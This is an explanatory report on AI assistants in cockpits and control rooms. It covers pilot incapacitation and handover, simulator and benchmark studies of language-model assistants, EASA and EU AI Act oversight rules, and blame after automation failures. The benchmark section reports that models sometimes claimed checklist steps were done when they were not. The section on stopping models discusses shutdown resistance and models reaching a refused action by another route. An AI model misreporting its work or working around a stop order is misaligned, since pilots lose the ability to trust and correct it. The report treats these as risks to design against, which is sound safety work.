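Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poorer thinking that follow waking. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies, 45 of which measured how long the effect lasts. Reported durations ranged from zero to 35 minutes. After a one-hour nap at night, for example, response speed on a memory task recovered within 9 to 15 minutes in one experiment but took 24 minutes in a similar one. Logical reasoning took 27 minutes.

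The 35 minutes is the top of the reported range, but it may not be a safe upper limit for pilots. All but two of the 70 studies took place in laboratories, mostly with healthy adults who were not pilots. Most of the studies of duration also treated sleep inertia as over once performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline. A small experiment can easily miss a remaining difference, which would make recovery look faster than it was.

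The review found short naps, light and caffeine to be the most promising remedies, but nobody had tested any of them in an aircraft. It also found no consistent evidence about which mental tasks suffer most, so designers can't yet use research to choose which tasks are safe to give a half-awake pilot.

### Crews coming back together

*Ancillary Report on Task 4* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes how German researchers tested an interrupted rest in an A320 simulator. They had planned for ten crews, but after ten months of recruiting, only five took part. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. In each crew, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat.

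For two crews, the rest period ended as planned after two and a half hours, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes later. For the other three, the rest ended early, after 67 minutes, because of news that the destination had closed, and the fire started 3 minutes later. By then, the two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings had been awake for about 4 minutes.

| Average minutes from the fire warning | Rest ended as planned (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
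|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The researchers saw no clear difference in the urgent steps. Much of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, a step the researchers do not consider time-critical.

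These results are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both pilots' tasks, and that crew's times measure how fast a captain works alone rather than how fast a sleepy pilot works. The two woken pilots with recordings were also in light sleep, and waking from deep sleep would probably have been harder.

The researchers add, citing the 2023 review, that sleep inertia generally affects speed less than accuracy. But according to the review's summary, most studies found that speed was affected at least as much. If the review is right, speed was a reasonable measure, but five crews are too few to settle the question.

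The pilots' comments may be more useful. Crews whose rest had been cut short found it difficult to work as a crew again because one pilot had just woken and had been out of the loop for so long. One captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. He later wondered whether such arrangements might lead to unsafe decisions elsewhere.

The captain might also be in poor condition. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. If an assistant calls the second pilot, both pilots may therefore be impaired, and the assistant shouldn't assume that the one who stayed awake is in better condition.

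*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a second experiment, in an A350 simulator in Munich, that shows why reuniting the crew is still worthwhile. Zon and Roelen report that one pilot, alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed it together. Pilots who called their colleague early, when they expected the work to increase, reported a lower workload than those who waited.

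### What a returning pilot must know

Before the rest begins, the pilots should agree on what would end it and where they would divert. Zon and Roelen recommend discussing alternative airports and their weather in detail. The resting pilot then returns to familiar options that both pilots considered while alert.

If the other pilot has collapsed, the returning pilot first needs to know whether the aircraft is safe. If it is, she can move her colleague away from the controls and begin first aid with help from the cabin crew. Rutten and colleagues warn of confusion about who is leading, because the cabin crew may expect clear orders from a pilot who has only just woken up. They suggest that pilots and cabin crew discuss this before the flight.

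After that she needs the aircraft's position, fuel, faults and clearances, the weather ahead, and anything that changed while she slept. A complete log of the assistant's actions would be too much to read then. The display might start with "Captain not responding since 03:12. Autopilot on, level at 36,000 feet. No faults. One controller message unanswered." She could open the details later. Text messages between controllers and the aircraft would also help, because she could read instructions she had slept through.

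The assistant should keep flying throughout and hand over control only when the pilot explicitly accepts it. Returning the tasks one at a time would make the handover easier. She could take the radio first, then the choice of airport, and finally the controls.

A colleague who is awake can also seem more capable than he is. A pilot who has an anxiety attack after a system failure may sit upright and seem to be coping, so the returning pilot may not realise that nobody has started the checklist. The assistant could help by listing which actions the other pilot has completed, without trying to diagnose him.

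### Who decides that the operator is fit

The simplest rule is to let the returning pilot decide when she is ready, but she may misjudge it. The 2023 review found that how alert people felt did not clearly match how well they performed, and Zon and Roelen warn that a newly woken pilot may overestimate her ability. Some people are more cautious, like the pilot who declared himself unfit in the A320 simulator.

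A fixed waiting time before handing control back avoids relying on the recovering operator's judgement. EASA's guidance allows short naps of up to 45 minutes on the flight deck, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot may take control. In the European experiments, the woken pilot was not allowed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes. Most pilots in the A350 simulator had difficulty following this procedure. Several called it artificial and found it especially unrealistic for a captain to sit and watch an emergency.

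People would probably break such a rule in a real fire. A more workable version would let a woken pilot read out checklists and question decisions at first, while the assistant or the other pilot kept the controls. If the other pilot is unconscious, the assistant could keep flying for longer and ask her to confirm major decisions against the plan made before her rest. This seems practical, but nobody has tested it.

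A pilot recovering from an illness may regain some abilities before he is fit to fly. The Lufthansa co-pilot who had a seizure could walk to the door and open it while he was still unfit. If another pilot is available, that pilot should decide when to hand back the controls, and should not do so just because the sick pilot feels better. A lone pilot has nobody on board to decide this. The assistant can check only whether her actions make sense, and a doctor on the radio may learn little more from her voice.

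### When a confused pilot presses cancel

An invented example shows how a designer might weigh the two errors. Suppose there is a 31% chance that the pilot is incapacitated when the assistant takes over, as in one row of the previous section's table on unanswered questions, and that a single button press cancels the takeover. If fit pilots cancel it 99% of the time, and 5% of incapacitated pilots press the button by accident or in confusion, about 2.2% of cancellations would come from incapacitated pilots.

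If cancelling took two deliberate actions, perhaps 97% of fit pilots and 1% of incapacitated ones would complete them. The share of cancellations that come from incapacitated pilots would fall to about 0.5%, but the share of fit pilots who fail to regain control would rise from 1% to 3%. A single press is probably still better near the ground, where a fit pilot may have to take over instantly from an assistant that is making a mistake. In cruise, the pilot usually has time for the second action.

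The assistant can also keep protecting the flight after the pilot cancels its takeover. It could return the controls at once, keep monitoring the flight path and ask her a question that requires thought. If she answers sensibly and flies normally, it leaves her in control. If she stops responding or descends towards high ground, it can take over again on this new evidence, after a clear warning and with the cancel button still working.

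## Assistants built on learned and language models

The Cranfield checklist assistant followed a script, so an engineer could have listed every action it could take. An assistant built by machine learning learns its behaviour from examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, follow instructions and operate other software. It may cope with a failure that no checklist covers, but its developers can't list everything it might do.

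### What changes when the assistant is trained

The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had two descent modes, which a manual could describe and investigators could simulate afterwards. A language model has no comparable list of modes. Its next action depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and the documents or readings it has received. A pilot can learn only what it usually does, and a software update may make some of that knowledge out of date. According to EASA, AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in data quality and operating conditions.

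Engineers normally check aviation software against written requirements, but EASA warns that these may not fully describe learned behaviour. It therefore asks for "learning assurance", in which developers also check the training data and test how well the model handles cases that were not in it. They must also declare the conditions the system is built for (its operational design domain). This is fairly simple for a camera that looks for obstacles, because an aircraft can measure visibility and stop relying on the camera in fog. It is much harder for a language model that answers questions, because no instrument measures how far a question is from the training data.

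Language models can also produce false statements, called hallucinations, that read just like true ones. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and the model uses them to write its answer. The pilot can also check the passages, but that takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

Ordinary language makes instructions easy to give, but an assistant can easily misunderstand them. During an engine fire, "leave number two for now" could mean keeping engine 2 running or skipping the second checklist item. Pilots already repeat a controller's clearance aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. An assistant could similarly turn the instruction into an exact command, such as "Engine 2 fuel stays ON", and display it before acting.

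### The MIT cockpit study

In *A Pilot Study*, presented in March 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs tested two assistants in recreated fatal accidents. They randomly assigned each of 23 pilots to one assistant and did not reveal which one until after the flights.

The team designed the first assistant, LISA. It received the aircraft's speed, position, fuel and engine readings, and used written rules and machine learning to compare the flight with reports of earlier accidents and near-accidents. It gave short spoken and on-screen alerts without being asked.

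The second was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the only language model in the flight tests. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. Its instructions named the aircraft and the two airports, and it answered only when the pilot spoke or typed a question.

Each pilot flew alone in a simulated Beech G36, a small single-engined aircraft, from Telluride in the Colorado mountains. The aircraft was at its maximum legal weight and the air was 39°C, so it performed as if it were at about 14,000 feet. The wind favoured runway 09, but runway 27 was safer because runway 09 slopes uphill towards a box canyon.

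In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. Pilots could recognize this from a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700, and they passed only if they abandoned the takeoff. In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, and pilots had up to two attempts to reach 14,500 feet. They needed to take off with the flaps up, although most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended.

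| | Claude 3 Opus with documents | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 11 | Probably 10 |
| Abandoned the takeoff with the weak engine | None | 80% |
| Reached 14,500 feet in the second scenario | 4 (36%) | All |

Arnold and colleagues do not give the size of the LISA group, but 80% would be a whole number of pilots in a group of ten, not twelve. They excluded pilots who refused to fly in those conditions, which may account for the other two. If the group had ten pilots, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 4,500 experiments for the first scenario and once in 260 for the second.

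The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it has more than one possible cause. LISA received the engine readings and Claude did not. A pilot who had missed the low reading had no reason to ask about it, so Claude had little chance to catch the fault. The first scenario is good evidence for alerts that don't depend on a question, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model with the same readings would have done worse than LISA.

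The test of LISA may also have been easy. LISA compared flights with accident reports, and its developers based the test scenarios on two real accidents. They don't say whether its collection included the reports on those accidents. An unfamiliar kind of accident would be a harder test.

The warning that a language model can cause accidents is based on the experience of two pilots. Nine of the eleven pilots in the Claude group stopped using it after the first scenario, and many had found it long-winded. The other two consulted it in the second scenario, got wrong advice about the flaps, and crashed. The model had applied the usual rule for training aircraft to the G36, although the G36's manual was among its documents.

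These two crashes don't show that the model raised the accident rate. Five of the nine pilots who had stopped using it also crashed, and if the seven crashes had been distributed randomly among the eleven pilots, both users would have crashed 38% of the time. The experiment also had no group without an assistant. It does show how such an accident could happen. According to Arnold and colleagues, a false answer reassured a pilot who had doubts about the flaps.

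LISA was also limited because pilots could ignore it. One new pilot deliberately ignored it, then gave it the lowest rating and blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

### What newer models can do

Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is now several generations old. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring and could read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit. After an opening instruction, the pilot flying did not intervene.

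The test had 73 tasks, including engine fires, electrical failures and landing gear that would not extend. Each model tried every task three times. To succeed, it had to put every relevant control and system into the state the aircraft's handbook required without breaking a safety rule. Breaking a rule meant failure even if the model later corrected the mistake.

| Model | Tries that succeeded | Tries that broke no safety rule | Tasks on which all three tries succeeded |
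|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (lowest) | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

These results can't be compared directly with the MIT study because Yuan and colleagues tested no Claude model, and their models operated the controls instead of advising a pilot. The models also had no access to the emergency procedures or checklist that any real assistant would have, so their scores probably understate what such an assistant could do.

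In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the essential results, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone. A human pilot could finish the job if she knew which items remained, but she couldn't rely on the model's closing message, which in some runs listed steps as done that the model had not carried out. The display should therefore take the state of each switch from the aircraft rather than from that message.

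The models were also inconsistent. In 31% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. When a model missed a step, it had often performed that step in another run of the same task. A pilot who had seen the assistant handle an alternator failure correctly would have little reason to expect it to do so again.

Better general ability reduced errors that sounded reasonable less than other errors. Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed attempts by four of the models. In 39%, the model gave a reason for its action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook, which resembles the flap error in the MIT study. Some of these reasons recurred across several models, in 20 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only 40% of its attempts at those tasks, compared with 80% on control tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models.

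A second language model would therefore be a poor check on the first for this kind of mistake, because both may make it. Ordinary software that compares each proposed action with that aircraft's handbook would be a more independent check.

### Prototypes in simulators and aircraft

The EU-funded HAIKU project developed two flight-deck assistants. One directs a pilot startled by a sudden event to the most important instruments. Most of its alarms may be false, as with incapacitation alarms, but a false alarm does much less harm if the assistant only highlights an instrument. The other assistant proposes a new route or airport when the original plan no longer works.

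JARVIS, another EU-funded project, tested an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the pilots simulated taxiing and takeoff, cruise, and preparation for landing, each once with the assistant and once without. During taxiing, the assistant followed the pilots' radio exchanges with the controller to keep track of instructions and clearances. With this ability, the pilot in the earlier diversion example would not have to enter the clearance herself.

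The JARVIS researchers recorded where the pilots looked, what they decided, and how the assistant affected workload and situation awareness. They were still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the tests. The eye tracking should help show whether the assistant freed the pilots' attention or took up more of it, which the Cranfield interviews could not show.

A Stanford University group has tested a language-model assistant in a real aircraft. An earlier simulator version, *LeRAAT* (2025), used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to retrieve information from aircraft manuals, emergency procedures and regulations. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the later, iPad-based version and one without. The team wanted to know how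 the assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures.

The researchers had not finished analysing the results in January 2026 but had already built a new version of the assistant that can speak and process images. Unlike the MIT study, these flights include a comparison with unaided pilots. But test pilots are unusually good at diagnosing failures, so they may gain less from the assistant than ordinary pilots would, or may be better at spotting its mistakes.

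The Stanford developers present speed as the main benefit, since the assistant can search checklists and manuals within seconds. How much that helps depends on whether the pilot must then check the answer. An assistant that opens the right page of the manual saves the pilot the search, and the pilot then reads the manufacturer's own wording. One that summarizes the page also saves reading time, but brings back the risk of a false statement.

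### How critical a learned component may be

Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA set an initial limit on the levels at which it would accept learned components, and the limit depends on whether the learning was supervised or unsupervised. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answers, such as images that people have marked "obstacle". Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data.

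| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | No | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | No | No |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Yes | No |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes |

EASA says the limit exists because the industry has little experience with the guidance and there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of its more demanding objectives. Designers also may not lower the level of a component inside the learned part of a system, though elsewhere in aviation they sometimes can if an independent component would catch its errors.

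Under this limit, a learned component could not control the engine assistant's fuel cutoff, because cutting fuel to the only working engine just after takeoff could kill everyone on board. A learned component might still rank airports for a diversion if the pilot could easily check the list. Better test scores alone would not lift the restriction, because the level depends on what a failure could do, not on how rarely the component fails.

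EASA says the proposed Issue 03 would extend the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it also opens the way to ready-made models such as large language models, under strict limits on criticality. Neither source says whether levels A and B would remain excluded.

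Under a change described in the summary, EASA would let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The concession would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it. If the old exclusion stayed in place, some learned components now barred at level B might qualify at level C. LeClair and colleagues reasoned similarly about ground collision avoidance.

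EASA is developing binding rules separately from this guidance, and more cautiously. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

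### Trained to stop and made to stop

Several AI companies publish documents on how their general-purpose models should behave, including when a person wants to stop them. Microsoft's draft code, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

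The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own, and ask them to keep to an agreed scope when they work independently. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to pause, correct or shut it down. Claude may object openly but may not resist through deception or sabotage.

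All three companies want their models to accept being stopped, but they wrote the documents for general use, not for a flight deck. OpenAI and Anthropic both rank the AI company's instructions first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. On an aircraft, the pilot would be the user, so an avionics company would have to state in its own, higher-ranking instructions that the assistant must stop at once when the pilot orders it to.

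Even then, the model would only be following a learned rule, which it could fail to apply. It might not recognise "hold on, not that one" as an order to stop, or might mistake the pilot's voice for a passenger's. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect. Testing can reduce the doubt, but to show with 95% confidence that a model ignores fewer than one stop order in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The result would apply only to the kinds of orders and situations tested, and engineers might have to repeat the trials after an update.

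A stop control must be outside the model to work regardless of what the model does. All the model's commands could pass through a simple gate that the pilot closes with a button. The model could still produce commands, but none would reach the fuel switch. As with any override, the button and the gate must not depend on the computer that runs the model. The gate has so few states that engineers can test it far more completely than a language model.

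Besides blocking all commands, the gate could use conventional software to pass only those on a fixed list, enforce a veto window, or hold every fuel cut until the pilot approves it. The model could output any command, but the aircraft would accept only a small set of actions, which would restore some of the certainty of a scripted assistant.

Training still matters because closing a gate does not resolve an unfinished task. A model that responds well to an order to stop can report which checklist items are incomplete and avoid proposing the refused action again. It also should not seek the same result another way, such as by asking a ground operator to send the command. A design that relied on the gate alone would have to anticipate every such workaround.

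### Support tool or member of the crew

De Vos (2026), in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, describes a joint paper in which the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations accept AI only as a support tool. They say it should offer options instead of directives, and a pilot's action should always override it. They reject "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can examine, and want AI to meet the same certification standards as other aircraft equipment.

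The associations mainly argue that if pilots are accountable for the outcome, they need matching control over the systems they use and an understanding of how those systems work. They also argue that people can recognise that something is wrong even when the data look normal, and that relying too much on AI would weaken this skill.

Developers have mostly made their case through their own projects and have not answered the associations point by point. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told Stanford Report that many accidents stem from human error and that getting the right information to pilots quickly could make flying much safer. Airbus has similar near-term aims. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company in May. The associations could accept much of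 this, since they also see a use for AI decision support when workload is high.

The main disagreement is about how such assistants will be used next. The German Aerospace Centre, which ran the JARVIS tests, said the results would show how far such an assistant could support flights with one pilot at the controls for part or all of the journey. An assistant that helps two pilots would then also be used to argue for removing one of them.

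The associations don't want AI to be an "executive agent", which seems to rule out an assistant that chooses and performs actions itself. It is less clear whether they would object to one that moves a switch after the pilot has approved the action, as the Delft checklist did after a button press. Autopilots have moved flight controls for decades, so the associations presumably object more to a machine choosing an action than to a machine performing one.

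The danger found in the MIT study would remain even if AI were kept in an advisory role. Claude 3 Opus had no access to the controls and advised pilots only when asked. Both pilots who asked about the flaps could reject the answer, but they had asked because they did not know the right setting. For a question like that, the assistant could show the takeoff page of the aircraft's manual instead of an answer in the model's own words.

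## Legal duties and responsibility for the outcome

Two pilots crashed in a simulator after following a language model's wrong advice about the flaps. In a real aircraft, each would have been legally responsible for the takeoff, because aviation law puts one person in charge of a flight and does not let that person transfer the responsibility to a machine.

### The pilot in command

Under the US rule, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and is "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. The international rule, which European law repeats, makes her responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers a captain while a colleague or an AI assistant is flying.

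Final authority settles disputes between people, such as a captain and an airline manager who disagree about a diversion, but it doesn't override the limits built into the aircraft. For example, the flight computers on an A320 limit how far the captain can bank, even though she has final authority in law. Regulators accepted that limit when they certified the aircraft. The rules that set the pilot's duty are separate from the rules that govern the controls she needs to carry it out.

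"Responsible" has several legal meanings. A regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, and a criminal court can punish her for her own fault. Someone else usually pays the compensation. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline must compensate a dead passenger's family up to a set limit even if nobody was at fault. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective assistant may have to pay too.

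### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. Article 14, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a "high-risk" system while it is in use. High-risk is a legal category that includes many AI safety components. The supplier must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both. The people who oversee it must be able to:

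- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

In the engine drill, the pilot would disregard a recommendation to shut down engine 2, override a fuel cut during its countdown, or reverse the cut by turning the fuel back on. The stop button must bring the system to a safe state, so it cannot leave the fuel valve half closed.

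The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article gives no numbers, so a supplier could argue that a five-second veto window is enough. The provision on automation bias is especially weak because knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. Similarly, reminders to watch the road did not prevent every crash in the 2018 test-track study. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

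Article 14 does not make the overseer liable for failing to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A guide by SAIG adds that these people must be able in practice to recognise a problem and intervene in time.

Article 14 is law but does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

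An assistant in a power-grid control room could therefore come directly under Article 14. Assistants in most vehicles will not, because the Act leaves the requirements for cars, trains, ships' equipment and drones to each sector's own rules. Annex I doesn't cover the design of crewed aircraft, but under Article 108, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules.

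The 2026 regulation extended that duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. These include the articles on crew training and flight operations. The extension has applied since 27 July 2026. But a duty to "take into account" is weaker than a duty to "apply", so Article 14 alone will not give an airline pilot a right to a stop button.

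### The European aviation proposal

EASA took the first step towards such rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped draft it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon.

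120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site, says that EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The proposal therefore does not cover a learned component that controls the fuel cutoff.

For systems within its scope, the proposal includes a section on human-centred design. It requires the system to explain its output in a form the operator can use during the operation, and to support shared situation awareness, changes in who does which task, and error handling. In a September 2026 paper, EASA summarised human oversight as a clear and workable role that includes "training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". Recovery is a useful addition to Article 14, which goes no further than stopping the system, because a pilot who has halted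 the assistant must still fly the aircraft and finish the checklist.

In *Navigating the Runway*, an article by the training publisher Halldale, EASA said that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records throughout a system's service. The European Cockpit Association warned in the same article against rules that might seem to grant AI "operational authority, even limited". That is an objection to Level 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority. EASA's safeguards are to limit how critical the first systems may be and to require more assurance as the risk rises. These measures reduce the harm a bad decision can do, but they don't address the pilots' objection to giving AI authority to make decisions.

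Comments on the proposal closed on 10 February 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. The list of recent AI work in EASA's September 2026 paper includes neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-in-command rules | In application | The pilot |
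| AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, not yet in application | Suppliers of high-risk systems, but not makers of crewed aircraft directly |
| AI Act, Article 108 | In application | The European Commission, when it writes aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| Second aviation proposal | Announced for 2026 | Nobody yet |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 and proposed Issue 03 | Guidance | Nobody |

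Final adoption of NPA 2025-07 would not by itself change the fourth row much. Detailed specifications are EASA's technical standards, and they get most of their force from regulations that refer to them. The second proposal is meant to supply those references. Until they are in place, a manufacturer still has to meet the ordinary certification rules, including the one on autopilot disconnects, and EASA can set special conditions for a design that those rules were not written to cover.

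### The moral crumple zone

None of these texts settles whether an operator who could have overridden the assistant but did not should take the blame for the result. In a 2019 essay, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame an operator who had little control over the system that failed. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

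One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the command to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, and they later cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions were the main factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, procedures and the design of the control room. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

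Elish describes a tendency for blame to fall on the nearest human, but she does not claim that operators are always innocent. Two well-chosen cases can't show how strong that tendency is. The 737 MAX is a partial counterexample, because much of the blame went to Boeing, which in 2021 agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. US prosecutors also charged one individual, a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA over training, and a jury acquitted him.

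### The case for an identifiable person

The opposing view is that accountability must ultimately rest with someone who can answer for the outcome. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, told The Air Current that accountability "can only reside with a human actor", or with an organisation made up of humans. A machine can't explain itself to an inquiry, lose a licence or be deterred by a penalty.

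Supporters of this view also have two practical arguments. A pilot who knows she will be held responsible for a flight has a reason to check the assistant and refuse to use a bad one. And if responsibility is spread over hundreds of engineers, testers and managers, each can truthfully say she controlled only a small part of the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make this problem worse, because even their makers can't fully predict what the machines will do.

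The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to keep "ultimate responsibility always" and sole authority to decide. The two demands support each other because a pilot who was no longer responsible for the flight would have a weaker claim to make the final decisions. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, also plans to keep a pilot responsible when it moves that pilot to the ground.

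These arguments are good reasons to name someone in advance, but weaker reasons to name the person nearest the controls. Once its main provisions are in force, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will make an authorised company answerable for how a car drives when it can drive itself without supervision and is doing so. The person in the driving seat will generally commit no offence through the way the car drives itself. She will become responsible again if the car signals her to take over and she has had enough time to do so.

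This works because nobody expects her to supervise the car. At EASA's Level 2, the pilot supervises all the time, so the company can always reply that the pilot should have stepped in.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

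The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because false alarms might otherwise have caused needless hard stops. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

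Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded it had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at a work phone that displayed messages from Uber.

The safety driver probably could have prevented Herzberg's death. At 44 mph, the car was about 110 metres away 5.6 seconds before the crash. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 67 metres. This assumes she could see Herzberg from far enough away in the dark, but the investigators also thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

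In 2019 the board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and no adequate measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's job is to prevent accidents, so its findings did not establish legal guilt.

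Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Because of the plea and the settlement, no court had to decide how to divide the fault between the driver and the company.

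The outcome of the case fits Elish's account, since Vasquez, the only person in the car, got a criminal record, while Uber, which had removed her colleague and disabled the backup brakes, faced no charge. The case fits less well on control, because Vasquez had a working brake and steering wheel, a clear job and probably enough time. If she was watching a show, most people in her job would recognise that as wrong. If she was reading work messages, Uber had given her two tasks that she could not do at once, and much of the blame should move to Uber.

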